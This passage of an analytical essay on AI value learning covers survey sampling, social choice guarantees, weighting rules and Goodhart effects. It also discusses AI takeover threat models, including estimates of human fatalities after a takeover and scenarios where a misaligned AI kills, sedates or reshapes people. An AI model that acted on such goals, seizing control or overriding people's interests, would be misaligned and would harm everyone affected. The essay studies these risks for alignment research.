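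Human writing is a more promising source of unlisted values. Pope notes that developers will train powerful systems on data that people produced, and that training data usually matter more than the details of the learning process. Books and letters mention many things that no designer would put in an objective, including quiet. If written material and the reward signal each had a 40% chance of missing quiet, and those chances were independent, there would be only a 16% chance that both missed it. Breadth helps here because the values come from different sources, which matters more than the number of values.

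But a model could learn from text that people love quiet without coming to favour quiet itself. Pope wrote that large language models arguably show social instincts more skilfully than many people do. His critic preferred not to call them instincts, arguing that the models use some other mechanism to reproduce the social behaviour found in text and might behave very differently in unfamiliar conditions.

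The opposite worry is that one source of reward could crowd out everything else. *Reward button alignment*, a later analysis, considers an AI that learns the way a brain does and gets reward when a person presses a button. It concludes that if the developers set things up correctly, the AI really would want the person to press the button, and it compares the process to getting a human or an animal addicted to a drug. It presents this as a possible stage in a larger plan, not a complete solution. If the comparison is apt, a direct enough reward could produce a dominant value like the paperclip cluster in Pope's concession, however varied the system's other experience.

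### People as the precedent

Much of the confidence in the argument for breadth comes from the example of humans. Pope thought that alignment researchers gave too little weight to this example, the only one they can observe. In Pope's view, the human brain was by far the most general learning system in existence, and about seven billion people were examples of how such a system acquires values. Evolution selected only for reproduction, but it produced a reward system that responds to many things, and learning under that system produced a still wider range of values. On this reading, values multiply at each step, though Pope acknowledged that there had been only two steps so far.

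In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope later wrote that human value formation is "not that complex" and doesn't rely on principles very different from those behind current deep learning. If he is right, the system's values are more likely to overlap with human values, as the argument for breadth requires.

His critic argued from the same evidence that a system with a messy collection of learned values might be more like another evolved species than another human. People also satisfy their values in ways that abandon what those values originally tracked. For example, sweetness was once a sign of calories, but people invented sweeteners with hardly any. Many people who avoid heroin because they don't want to become addicts still overuse sweets or video games. Similarly, an AI that was truly helpful at roughly human ability might, once more powerful, replace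 the people it helped with artificial "people" who were easier to help.

Pope thought such replacements would very likely be conscious, because people who are sleepwalking or under some anaesthetics behave quite differently from people who are awake. The critic replied that this link between consciousness and behaviour holds in familiar conditions, but that new abilities can separate things that used to go together. A human illustrator who makes beautiful pictures on request takes some pride in the craft, but the critic guessed that an image generator has nothing like that pride. If pride in good work were one of the values nobody had listed, it would be lost even though beautiful pictures were still being made.

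The participants also disagreed about what people would do with unlimited power. One thought that giving a single person absolute power and superhuman intelligence would more likely than not end in catastrophe. Pope thought that few individuals would destroy the world. Even if 300 million would, he said, more than 95% of people wouldn't, and an alignment method with that success rate after billions of tests on systems of human ability would be promising. But someone could keep every living person safe and still have no interest in old buildings, so not destroying the world is a low standard for judging whether unlisted values would survive.

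*Foom & Doom 2*, another later essay, rejects the comparison for the kind of AI its author expects. It argues that, without some conceptual breakthrough, future AI will pursue its goals ruthlessly, won't care whether its own users live or die, and won't be even "slightly nice". Researchers who focus on language models are more optimistic, which the essay's author finds bizarre. So part of the dispute is about which kind of system will hold power. An argument based on the breadth of values in today's language models would give little reassurance if a different kind of AI replaced them.

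## How many people's values must be sampled to cover the rest?

A system that learns a thousand values from one person's reward button will miss whatever that person overlooks. Learning from a thousand people would give it a more varied source. A council could ask many residents what they care about and train the system on their answers, but it would need to know how many to ask.

The calculation resembles the one for values inside a single system, with people in place of learned values. If a share *p* of people hold a value, a random sample of *n* people misses it with probability

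$$(1-p)^n$$

| People asked | 1 in 100 hold it | 1 in 200 hold it | 1 in 1,000 hold it | 1 in 10,000 hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 5,000 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 0.7% | 61% |
| 50,000 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 0.7% |

As a rule of thumb, if a fraction *p* of people hold a value, a sample of about 3/*p* people gives a 95% chance of hearing about it. That means 300 people for a value that 1 person in 100 holds, and 3,000 for one that 1 in 1,000 holds. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows how many people hold each value. The size of the population hardly matters, so a sample of 3,000 would work about as well for a country as for a city.

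The formula overstates how well sampling works because it assumes that everyone is equally likely to be in the sample and that everyone voices every value they hold. If only one in ten people who hold a value mentions it, then a value that 1 person in 100 holds is as hard to find as one that 1 in 1,000 holds and always mentions, and 500 interviews have a 61% chance of missing it. An online survey will also miss residents who never go online, however many people it samples.

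### Estimating what nobody has mentioned

Many people can hold at least one rare value even when few people hold any particular one. Suppose there are 1,000 rare values and each person has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of holding each of them. A survey of 500 people would miss about 606 of these values, and about 45% of the people not surveyed would hold at least one of the missed values.

A real council couldn't do this calculation, because it wouldn't know how many values there were to find. It could still estimate how many new values the next respondent would add by taking the number of values that exactly one respondent mentioned and dividing it by the number of respondents. This is called the Good–Turing estimate. In the example, the council would hear roughly 394 rare values, about 303 of them from only one person, so the estimate would be 303/500, or about 0.61. The correct answer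 is also about 0.61, since the next resident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of holding each of the 606 missing values.

This works because if the council removes one respondent at random, it loses only the values that nobody else mentioned, an average of 303/500, or about 0.6 values. That is how many the removed person had added to those of the other 499, and the next person should add about as many.

The estimate doesn't measure how many values are missing. A rate of 0.61 fits 606 missing values each held by 1 person in 1,000 as well as it fits 60,600 each held by 1 in 100,000. The estimate also applies only to more interviews of the same kind. If a transport survey stops turning up new values, the council has learned only that it has heard most of what residents say about transport.

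### Five hundred Americans and three questions

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried something close to this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), using a process they call Moral Graph Elicitation. They recruited 500 people online, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three deliberately divisive questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. The third asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

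A chatbot running on the language model GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the answer should take into account. Many people began with a slogan, so the chatbot asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to at the time. It wrote up their answers as a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, which the participant could correct. About 97% of participants ended up with a card. The system merged cards that seemed to express the same value, and 95% of participants said the merged version represented them well.

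To connect the values, GPT-4 wrote stories about a person who moves from one value to another, and participants judged whether that person had become wiser. If most agreed that the person had, the two values were linked in a graph. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links. PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders devised to rank web pages, then ranked the values. A value ranks higher if participants judged it wiser than other highly ranked values.

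Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process. That is a good result on three divisive questions, but each participant had just spent about 15 minutes adding a value of their own to the graph, and people outside the sample might feel differently. The figure also doesn't cover values that the three questions would never bring up, such as a concern for old buildings, which someone advising a parent about homework has no reason to mention.

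The Good–Turing estimate requires the number of values that only one participant expressed. Klingefjord and colleagues don't report this number, but their totals limit how large it can be. If each participant contributed one card, at most 84 of the 85 values could each have come from only one person. The chance that the next participant would have added a new value was therefore at most about 17%, and probably well below that. However, merging cards lowers this figure even if the merged values were different.

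Some evidence suggests that the values apply beyond the question they were written for. Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants a mixture of cards, and participants endorsed 38.2% of those written for their own question and 38.3% of those written for the other two. But the system had picked the cards partly for their similarity to the participant's own value, so this was not a hard test.

The study's results are more encouraging for minority values that somebody has voiced. In 60 of the conversations, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. Their most common value, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of those conversations, or about 13. It rose to the top of the ranking for the abortion question as more judgements came in, whereas a simple vote count would have moved it down slightly. A council could use a similar method to stop common values from outweighing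 informed ones, but only for values that somebody in the sample had brought up.

### What the theorems promise people outside the sample

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) applies it to cases with too many people and issues to ask everyone about everything. Each data point is one randomly chosen person's opinion on one randomly chosen issue. A method then uses these data to choose among candidates, each of which consists of one position on each issue. A candidate might be one way for a language model to behave.

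For yes-or-no issues, Qiu shows that a candidate's agreement with the sample will be within *ε* of its agreement with the whole population, for all candidates at once and with probability at least 1 − *δ*, if the number of pairs |*S*| satisfies

$$|S|\ \ge\ \frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}\,\mathrm{VC}\left(\log \mathrm{VC}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here *c* is a constant, and VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures the candidates' flexibility as the largest number of issues on which they cover every possible combination of answers. If the candidates can differ freely on a thousand issues, one of them may fit the sample by luck but fit the population badly, so choosing safely takes more data. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula. Picking the candidate that agrees with the sample most often comes within 2*ε* of the best available candidate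 across the whole population, including people who weren't sampled.

But the guarantee concerns average agreement across issues, weighted by importance. Suppose quiet carries a thousandth of the total weight. A candidate that went against every resident's wishes on quiet would lose only 0.001 in average agreement, which is far too small to notice if *ε* is 0.01. There is also a 61% chance that a sample of 500 pairs includes none about quiet. And the weights cover only issues already on the list.

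More data wouldn't remove every difficulty. For issues with three or more options, Qiu proves results related to the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. If the system may adopt any combination of rankings, no method can reliably do all of the following: respect unanimous preferences, rank two options regardless of opinions about a third, and reach a clear answer whenever the population is not evenly split.

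*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) produces several statements instead of one, because averaging tends to lose minority views. Participants describe their views in their own words. A language model drafts statements and predicts how each participant would rate them, and the process assigns each participant to one statement, with equal numbers for each. The guarantee applies to any group large enough to deserve its own statement, which with five statements means at least a fifth of the participants. If every member of such a group would give some possible statement at least a certain rating, at least one of them must be assigned a statement they rate that highly.

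Fish and colleagues' guarantee covers statements that nobody wrote or thought of beforehand, which a vote on a fixed list cannot do. They also prove that the model drafting the statements doesn't need to read everyone's views. If opinions have a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a random sample is enough, with high probability, and its size doesn't depend on how many people take part. The process must still predict every participant's ratings, so the theorem covers people whose answers the drafting model never read, but not people who never answered.

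If 1 person in 100 holds a value, the list must have at least a hundred statements before those people are entitled to one of them. The sample size in the theorem grows with the fourth power of the number of statements, so going from five statements to a hundred multiplies it by at least 160,000. The theorem gives a sufficient sample size, and a smaller one might be enough in practice.

In a trial on abortion policy, Fish and colleagues produced five statements from the views of 100 US residents, then showed them to a new sample of 100. They assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the new participants, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. When GPT-4o, a later version of the model, wrote five statements in a single attempt, they did nearly as well, with 78.

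One of those five single-attempt statements called for making abortion a crime in all cases. Five of the new participants gave it the top rating and rated their assigned statement lower. This did not count as a failure by the process's own standard, which required at least 20 such people.

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) drops the assumption that the language model answers perfectly, and proves a guarantee that weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. It also replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length, and gives each group control of a share of that length in proportion to its size. If nine people in ten hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, the majority's view should fill nine tenths of the text. With a limit of 100 words, the people who hold a value shared by 1 in 100 are entitled to one word.

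### Do values have only a few dimensions?

A sample would cover many more values if people's many values were combinations of a few underlying ones. For example, a council that knew how residents felt about crowds, nature and sleep might predict that they want quiet, even if no one had mentioned it.

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an online essay, argues that human values must be low-dimensional if an AI system is to learn them at all. On this account, evolution could shape human motivation only through a few narrow channels in the brain, because a tiny genetic change had to be able to adjust behaviour. People's inconsistencies would then be an expected result of this compression, and a sign that there is less to learn than it seems.

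The essay supports this with a formula by the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, for a system that learns what an expert wants by watching the expert act. If the expert's goals are a weighted sum of *d* features of the world, it is enough to watch *m* demonstrations, where

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2d}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

Here *ε* is the acceptable shortfall, *δ* is the acceptable chance of failure, and *γ* sets how far ahead the expert plans. With *ε* at 0.1 and *δ* at 0.05, as in the essay, the formula gives these numbers:

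| How far ahead the expert plans | 10 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| About 100 steps | 120 million | 21 billion |

Having 10 dimensions instead of 1,000 reduces the number of demonstrations by a factor of nearly 200. The essay's author is confident in the direction of the effect but not in the numbers. The formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, so fewer than 21 billion might be enough to learn a thousand dimensions. It also assumes that the system is already given the *d* features and only has to learn how much each one matters. If quiet isn't one of those features, no number of demonstrations will add it.

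Some evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. Researchers have found that a few directions in a model's internal activity account for most of the effect of training on human preferences. In some experiments, models trained to write insecure code also began giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects, as if both behaviors depended on a single internal distinction between good and bad.

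One reader of the essay objected that a model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant", yet nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number. The direction is useful because the rest of the network already contains a detailed idea of an elephant. Similarly, a single direction for goodness might be easy to find and still depend on much knowledge about what is good. Another objection was that a few simple reward signals in the brain could produce complicated values, because people also learn from long and varied experience.

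Even if ten dimensions captured 95% of the differences in what people want, the remaining 5% is where one would expect to find values that few people hold. An analysis that looks for the main differences between people will also leave out values that everyone shares. If all residents want breathable air equally, for example, the survey will show no differences about air. The essay proposes a test of its claim. If values have about ten dimensions, predictions of a person's choices should stop improving much after about 150 comparisons between pairs of options. The result would be worth knowing, but it would apply only to the kinds of options people had compared.

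### What more respondents cannot add

A survey that records only how strongly people want things doesn't distinguish between kinds of value. A shopper who dislikes liquorice may eat it for a small discount, but no discount makes pork acceptable to a devout Muslim. If a system learned from many choices about food, films and hotels that everything has a price, it would try to estimate a price for religious commandments too. It might do well on every test of ordinary preferences and still be wrong about commandments, vows and taboos. A sample would therefore have to cover each kind of value as well as many people.

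Moral Graph Elicitation tries to record more than strength of preference, but one of its interviews shows how a religious value can change as it is recorded. A participant who opposed abortion on Christian grounds received a card under which the chatbot would help users adhere to *their* religious beliefs. The participant objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in a false religion would violate the participant's own faith. The chatbot explained that the card was about this participant's values, and the participant accepted it, "but only with fellow Christians". The card in the published transcript omits this restriction. The survey would therefore count this person's value as covered, although the card describes something closer to religious tolerance.

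People's answers about familiar cases also don't determine how they would judge unfamiliar ones. Suppose residents rate cities with up to ten street festivals a year, and ratings rise by about one point per festival. If *x* is the number of festivals, the rules *x* and *x* − *x*²/365 both fit. At ten festivals, they give 10 and 9.73, which a small survey could hardly tell apart. With a festival every day, they give 365 and 0. A larger survey of such cities could separate these two rules, but it could never separate the first from a rule that was identical up to ten festivals and fell sharply at eleven. Qiu's guarantee has the same limit, since it covers only issues drawn from the same distribution as the sample.

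If the council asked about a festival every day, people would answer, but most would be guessing. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that their graph may do poorly in situations very unlike any that people have faced, or where nobody has yet become wise. A powerful system is likely to create such situations.

People also hold values they can't put into words. A good interviewer can help people express them, as the chatbot did with participants who started from slogans. Asking people to judge examples also helps, because someone can tell that a public square is pleasant without knowing why, but the examples must happen to vary in whatever makes it pleasant. Yudkowsky's example of boredom is especially hard for a survey to capture. Almost everyone would hate to repeat one experience forever, so *p* is close to 1, but the survey still misses this value because almost nobody would think to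 mention it.

Some values don't exist yet. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that people who become parents or doctors develop values specific to those roles. A survey can learn these values from people who are already parents or doctors, even if most respondents are neither. But nobody yet holds the values specific to a way of life that hasn't been tried, so *p* is zero and a survey of any size will miss them. A later survey could find them, as long as people could still change what the system pursued.

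## Does giving a value a small weight protect it?

Suppose the council's survey succeeds, and the system gives quiet a hundredth of the total weight. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem no longer applies, because the proxy now increases with quiet. But the residents could still end up with no quiet, depending on how the system combines its values.

### A hundredth of the weight

In an invented example, a system divides one unit of resources between income, which has a weight of 0.99, and quiet, which has a weight of 0.01. If the system maximises the weighted sum 0.99*a* + 0.01*b*, where *a* is income's share and *b* is quiet's, moving resources from income to quiet loses 99 times as much score as it gains. Quiet therefore gets nothing, just as it would if the objective left it out.

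People rarely value things this way, since the first quiet evening of the week matters more to them than the seventh. A system can allow for this by scoring each value with a function that rises more and more slowly, such as a square root or a logarithm. The table shows the amount allocated to quiet under five rules.

| What the system maximises | Quiet's share |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the shares | 0% |
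| Weighted sum of their square roots | 0.01% |
| Weighted sum of their logarithms | 1% |
| Weighted sum of −1/share | 9% |
| Whichever of the two is worse off | 50% |

The three middle rows follow from one formula. Suppose that doubling the resources a value has divides the worth of a further unit by 2^*r*. Then the best shares satisfy

$$\frac{b}{a}=\left(\frac{0.01}{0.99}\right)^{1/r}$$

The value of *r* is ½ for the square root, 1 for the logarithm and 2 for −1/share. Quiet's share shrinks toward zero as *r* approaches zero, and the two shares approach equality as *r* grows. The rule can easily matter more than the weight. Under the square root, doubling quiet's weight roughly quadruples its share, while switching to the logarithm with the weight unchanged multiplies its share by about a hundred.

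If the system simply adds up the weighted values, the result also depends on how much of each value it can produce from the same resources. If a unit of resources produced a hundred times as much quiet as income, the system would put everything into quiet, because quiet's weight of 0.01 times 100 is slightly more than income's 0.99. The shape of the feasible set also affects the result. In Neth's example, the frontier between happiness and beauty is curved, and a system that adds the two up leaves some beauty if beauty has more than 5% of the weight and none if it has less.

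Diminishing returns don't guarantee a share either. The square root and the logarithm both make the first bit of quiet enormously valuable, which is the Inada condition in Wang and Huang's model. Suppose the system instead scores each value as log(1 + *x*), where *x* is the amount of resources it gets. Returns still diminish, but the first bit of quiet has only limited value. With one unit of resources to divide, the system again gives quiet nothing, and this doesn't change until it has 98 units. With 1,000 units, quiet gets about 9, or 0.9%. Under this rule, a small weight starts to protect a value only once the system has enough resources to nearly satisfy the others.

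### Values that bargain

The logarithmic rule can also be derived from the theory of bargaining. The mathematician John Nash proposed that two parties should agree on the outcome that maximises the product of their gains, measured from what each would have without a deal. A generalised version gives the parties unequal bargaining power. If neither would have anything without a deal, and their powers are 0.99 and 0.01, they maximise

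$$a^{0.99}\,b^{0.01}$$

The logarithm of this expression is 0.99 log *a* + 0.01 log *b*, so the bargain gives quiet 1% of the resources. If the "negotiated agreement" that Pope expects among a system's values works like this, each value gets resources in proportion to its influence. The units don't affect this split, because measuring quiet on a different scale only multiplies the product by a constant.

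But the bargain depends heavily on what each side would have without a deal. If quiet would have 20% of the resources without one, the bargain would give it that 20% plus a hundredth of the rest, or 20.8%. Unlike a person, a value inside a system can't walk away from a negotiation unless some part of the system can block plans on its behalf, and training may not produce such a part.

### The robot that stays on the left

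*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) examines a similar problem, in which a system is unsure which of several objectives is correct. A robot that can move along a row of three squares assigns a 50.1% probability to the objective of spending its time on the left square and 49.9% to that of spending it on the right. These probabilities act as weights in a plain sum, so the robot maximises expected reward by going left and staying there forever. The tiny difference in probability is enough to make the right square irrelevant to what it does.

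Armstrong argues that this behaviour is reasonable if returns are linear. Someone who cared only about the right-hand square, but didn't know in advance which square would be more likely, would still prefer a robot that commits to one square over a robot that wastes turns crossing the middle. In his view, we fear such outcomes because we know our values are not linear. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun would not be as good as one with both.

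He then gives the robot mildly diminishing returns. After it has spent *n* turns on a square, another turn there is worth 1/(log *n* + 1). If the robot also discounts the future slightly, its best policy is to visit both squares infinitely often, as long as neither square's probability is zero.

"Infinitely often" can still mean very rarely, so a positive weight may not protect a value in practice. Suppose the left square has a probability of 99% and the right one 1%, and crossing between them takes no time. The robot first goes right when another turn on the left is worth less than 0.01, which happens when log *n* reaches 98, after about 10⁴² turns. At a billion turns a second, that would take many times the present age of the universe.

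Adding compromise options doesn't necessarily protect a value with a small weight either. Armstrong adds squares that partly satisfy both objectives, including one that scores 0.7 on the left-hand objective and 0.5 on the right-hand one. When the two objectives are nearly equally probable, the robot goes to that square and stays, because the expected reward is 0.60 instead of 0.50. But when the left-hand objective has a probability of 99%, the compromise is worth 0.70 and the left square is worth 0.99, so the robot goes left. It would choose the compromise only if the left-hand objective had a probability below 62.5%.

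Armstrong concludes that there is no need for undue fear of Goodhart effects if a system meets four conditions:

- It weighs all the candidate objectives by their probability, instead of acting only on the likeliest.
- The ideal objective is among the candidates, and the system doesn't mark it down, for example for being complicated.
- The candidates are on a common scale.
- The system takes account of any diminishing returns in the ideal objective.

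He thinks the second condition is the hardest to ensure. A broad sample of values might help with it, but breadth also makes the third condition more important. Some of the many candidates will be unusually easy to satisfy, and a system without a common scale will focus on those. For example, it may be much easier to increase a variable labelled "humans have flourishing lives" than to give people flourishing lives.

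A reader doubted that a system could infer how quickly returns diminish, and worried that averaging over the possibilities would favour objectives whose returns diminish slowly. Someone replied that those objectives could be rescaled so that they wouldn't dominate. This would help, but a common scale doesn't determine which rule is correct, and a system that used the square root when people's values were logarithmic would give quiet a hundredth of what people wanted it to get.

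### A billionth of everything

If the system controlled far more than a city, people could do very well with much less than 1%. A billionth of the reachable galaxies would be about 20, by Moorhouse and MacAskill's count. This is why some researchers think people might survive even if a badly aligned AI took over.

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no concern for people would kill them because it could use what they depend on. It could burn the biosphere for energy, or surround the sun with solar collectors and leave the Earth to freeze. Horses survived the invention of cars because some people like having them around. An AI would spare people if it liked having them around more than it liked whatever it could make out of them. But Soares thinks making a highly capable AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

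The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that this tiny bit was the crux. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so even a very weak preference for or against human survival would matter more than the gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He pointed out that people would spend much more than that on goals such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He still thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions, mainly because of conflict or because the AI had other preferences about people or the Earth.

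Christiano argued that a messy mind is more likely to be at least a little kind, meaning that it spends some share of its resources on helping weaker beings get what they want. If a system's preferences have a trillion loosely related parts, there are many chances for at least one of them to be kind. Humans are the only example of such a mind so far, and he estimated that they spend well over a millionth of their resources on this kind of help.

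Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, estimated what AIs would give up by sparing people in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He thinks keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Keeping people only as digital copies might lose them about a trillionth. He guessed there was about an 85% chance that after a takeover the AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, either because they cared or because others, such as aliens, would reward them for it. He gave about a 70% chance that this motivation would both exist and be enough to protect people from the expansion.

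Even so, Greenblatt expected about half of all people to die after a takeover, and gave human extinction a 25% chance. A small motivation would not stop an AI from killing people if killing them made the takeover much more likely to succeed. It might also fail to protect them if AIs were impatient or in an industrial race. An AI might never get around to a very low priority, as often happens in human organisations. In a later comment, he gave only a roughly 35% chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive.

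A small share could also come from an agreement. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* describes a proposal by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom for a world with far more digital minds than people. Such a world would produce so much more that people could receive a worthwhile amount even if nearly everything went to the digital minds. For example, 1% of an economy a thousand times larger than today's would be ten times today's economy. The proposal relies on both sides keeping the deal, whereas Christiano's argument relies on what the AI wants.

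### Peaches and apples

One of Greenblatt's readers thought caring slightly about something didn't necessarily mean giving it a small share of resources. Unless they want variety, someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Even if preserving the Earth meant giving up only one galaxy out of billions, an AI with linear preferences would rather have the galaxy, because a galaxy is still enormously useful.

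Greenblatt replied that he would call the apple case a slight *preference*. By slight caring, he meant being willing to spend a small fraction of one's resources on something, however large those resources turned out to be. He gave the example of fairly utilitarian people, who probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. The reader thought this described some common human behaviour well, along with minds that work like a parliament of smaller agents, but not a typical system trained with reinforcement learning.

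The disagreement is largely about which row of the table describes a future AI. The reader assumes plain addition, and Greenblatt assumes something closer to the logarithm. A value needs a weight of one in a billion to receive a billionth of the resources under the logarithmic rule, and about one in 30,000 under the square root. Under plain addition, no small weight is enough unless protecting people is an exceptionally efficient way to raise the score.

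That last possibility looks remote for people with physical bodies. Another reader estimated how much computation an advanced civilisation could get from the matter needed to keep one person in minimal comfort. One second of that person's life would displace as much computation as all of today's computers could do in about three billion years. Although this is a tiny share of what a galaxy could compute, a system that adds things up linearly compares the person only with the computation displaced.

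A third objection in the same discussion is that, even if an AI has the fractional kind of caring about people, they may not be the only thing it cares about in this way. If it cared as much about a vast number of other things, their combined claims could outweigh the small delay needed to save people. Part of this difficulty appears under the logarithmic rule, where a value's share equals its weight divided by the total weight of everything the system values, so each added value shrinks that share.

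### The wrong value at a low weight

All of these calculations assume that the system holds the right value but gives it little weight. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this assumption in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that learning some humanlike values is different from learning all of them with a low weight. They also argue that an AI that is nice 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% of the way to good values, because it could behave that way for many reasons that would no longer apply once it could reshape the world.

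They also argue that an AI's other preferences would distort any preference with a small weight. People who want to conserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat animals alive, if they could. An AI that wanted to conserve humanity might similarly edit people into a version it liked better.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen even under the logarithmic rule. Suppose a city's old buildings have a weight of 0.01 and income has the rest. The system could leave the old town as it is, or gut the houses and put offices behind the façades. Suppose the second plan halves the score for old buildings and raises income by 1%. The total changes by

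$$0.99\log 1.01+0.01\log 0.5\;\approx\;0.0099-0.0069\;>\;0$$

so the system guts the houses. Any rise in income above about 0.7% would be enough. The rule does prevent total demolition, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but it allows a great deal of damage before that point. Setting aside 1% of the budget for old buildings doesn't help much if the other 99% of the system's concern influences what happens to them.

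Yudkowsky and Soares add that even a clear-sounding preference can mean many things. They consider an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards, including a wish for humanity's destruction. It might satisfy people's spite as readily as their love, or hold them forever to the values of the 2020s. If it counted nearly all living things as people, it might build a paradise for nematodes. They present these as illustrations rather than predictions, because they don't expect an AI to acquire such a preference.

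Yudkowsky and Soares's long list of bad interpretations doesn't show that any of them is likely. A shopping list can also be misread in countless ways, yet most shoppers come home with roughly the right food, and a system trained on human writing would know what people usually mean by freedom. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a system can know this without wanting it. Their examples show that "a little concern for people" is too vague to determine what would happen to people, but this is a weaker claim than saying that nearly every version of that concern would go badly.

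Soares had put a similar argument to Christiano. He doubted that humans were kind in the sense Christiano meant, since people who met a young alien civilisation would probably teach it about friendship instead of just giving it what it wanted. Christiano thought this made kindness sound much more fragile than it is. He argued that most people trying to help someone would try something else if they saw that the person hated the proposed help, and that they would not need a complete theory of what the person would want after ideal reflection.

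That answer is persuasive if the AI cares about people's objections. Soares was more worried about help that people would accept at every step but that would leave them in a situation they would never have chosen at the start. The exchange made him think it slightly more likely that a misaligned AI would warp people instead of killing them, but he didn't regard that as a good outcome.

### Alive but not flourishing

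*Pessimistic Shard Theory*, an online essay, argues that a system that cares a little about people could be worse than one that doesn't care at all. It accepts shard theory's claim that trained systems will probably pick up some humanlike values, but predicts that those values will be strong enough to keep people around and too weak to let them flourish. An indifferent system would leave a world without people, and so without human suffering. If a system does keep people, most of the things it could do to them are bad, according to the essay.

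In the comments, the author describes a superintelligence with three tendencies: it prevents deaths, makes diamonds and gains power. It finds that removing people's arms and legs would let it make more diamonds and gain more power. This would also prevent some deaths, because people would get into fewer fights and be less able to jump off bridges. The plan fits all three tendencies, and nothing in the system makes it consider whether anyone would be happy with the result.

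The example resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, with "people are alive" as a proxy that omits almost everything that makes life worth living. A large weight on survival would not fix this, and could make it worse by keeping more people alive for longer without those things.

Several readers were unconvinced. One thought that most of the harm in the essay's examples came from people failing to foresee the consequences of their actions, and that greater intelligence would make such failures less common. The examples included people who refuse to end their dying parents' lives and instead send them to "torturous" hospices or to nursing homes, because they care about their parents but not enough to put them ahead of their own work or leisure. Another reader pointed out that an advanced AI could presumably end hunger and disease, and wondered what suffering would be left. A third objected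 that a world where the AI merely refused to let suffering people die might still contain more good than bad. The author answered that resources not needed to keep people alive would go to the system's other goals, and expected more suffering than flourishing overall.

Another criticism was that an AI whose main problem is that it doesn't support euthanasia already has values close enough to human ones to be past the most dangerous stage. This works against the hospice example but not the diamond example, where the system shares almost no values with people except an aversion to their deaths.

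The essay also leaves out an easier way for a system to satisfy a goal of only keeping people alive. It might sedate them permanently, since unconscious people need less space and cause less trouble. This would involve little or no suffering, so it would be about as bad as extinction. For partial care to be worse than indifference, suffering must be useful to the system's other goals or easier to allow than to prevent. Even then, partial care could be better on average if it led to good lives often enough. If a miserable life is as bad as a good life is good, it would have to produce more good lives than miserable ones. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that ratio. The author guessed that giving a randomly chosen human godlike power would lead to vast suffering 40% of the time, but only 5% of the time if that person's values were first worked out through something like ideal reflection.

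## Can a system avoid harming values it was never told about?

A value can be given even a small weight only if somebody includes it in the objective. Surveys miss some values, and nobody holds certain others yet, so any objective will leave some out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem implies that a powerful optimiser will drive the omitted values to their minimum, because preserving them doesn't raise its score. Researchers have tried three ways of giving a system a reason to preserve them anyway: having it treat the objective as incomplete evidence, having it study the world as people have left it, and penalising it for changing what it could do later. Much of this work concerns *side effects*, meaning changes the task didn't require, such as a robot breaking a vase while carrying a box across a room.

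### The objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses the fact that designers write an objective with particular situations in mind. In its example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She considers maps with only dirt and grass, and picks an objective that works well on them. The robot then encounters lava. Alice's objective doesn't penalize lava, so a robot that follows it literally drives straight in.

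An objective that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's maps, so her choice is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava. The robot therefore works backwards from the objective she wrote to the ones she might have meant. Let *w* be a possible set of true weights, one for each feature of the world, and let *w̃* be the weights Alice wrote. Then

$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp\left(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

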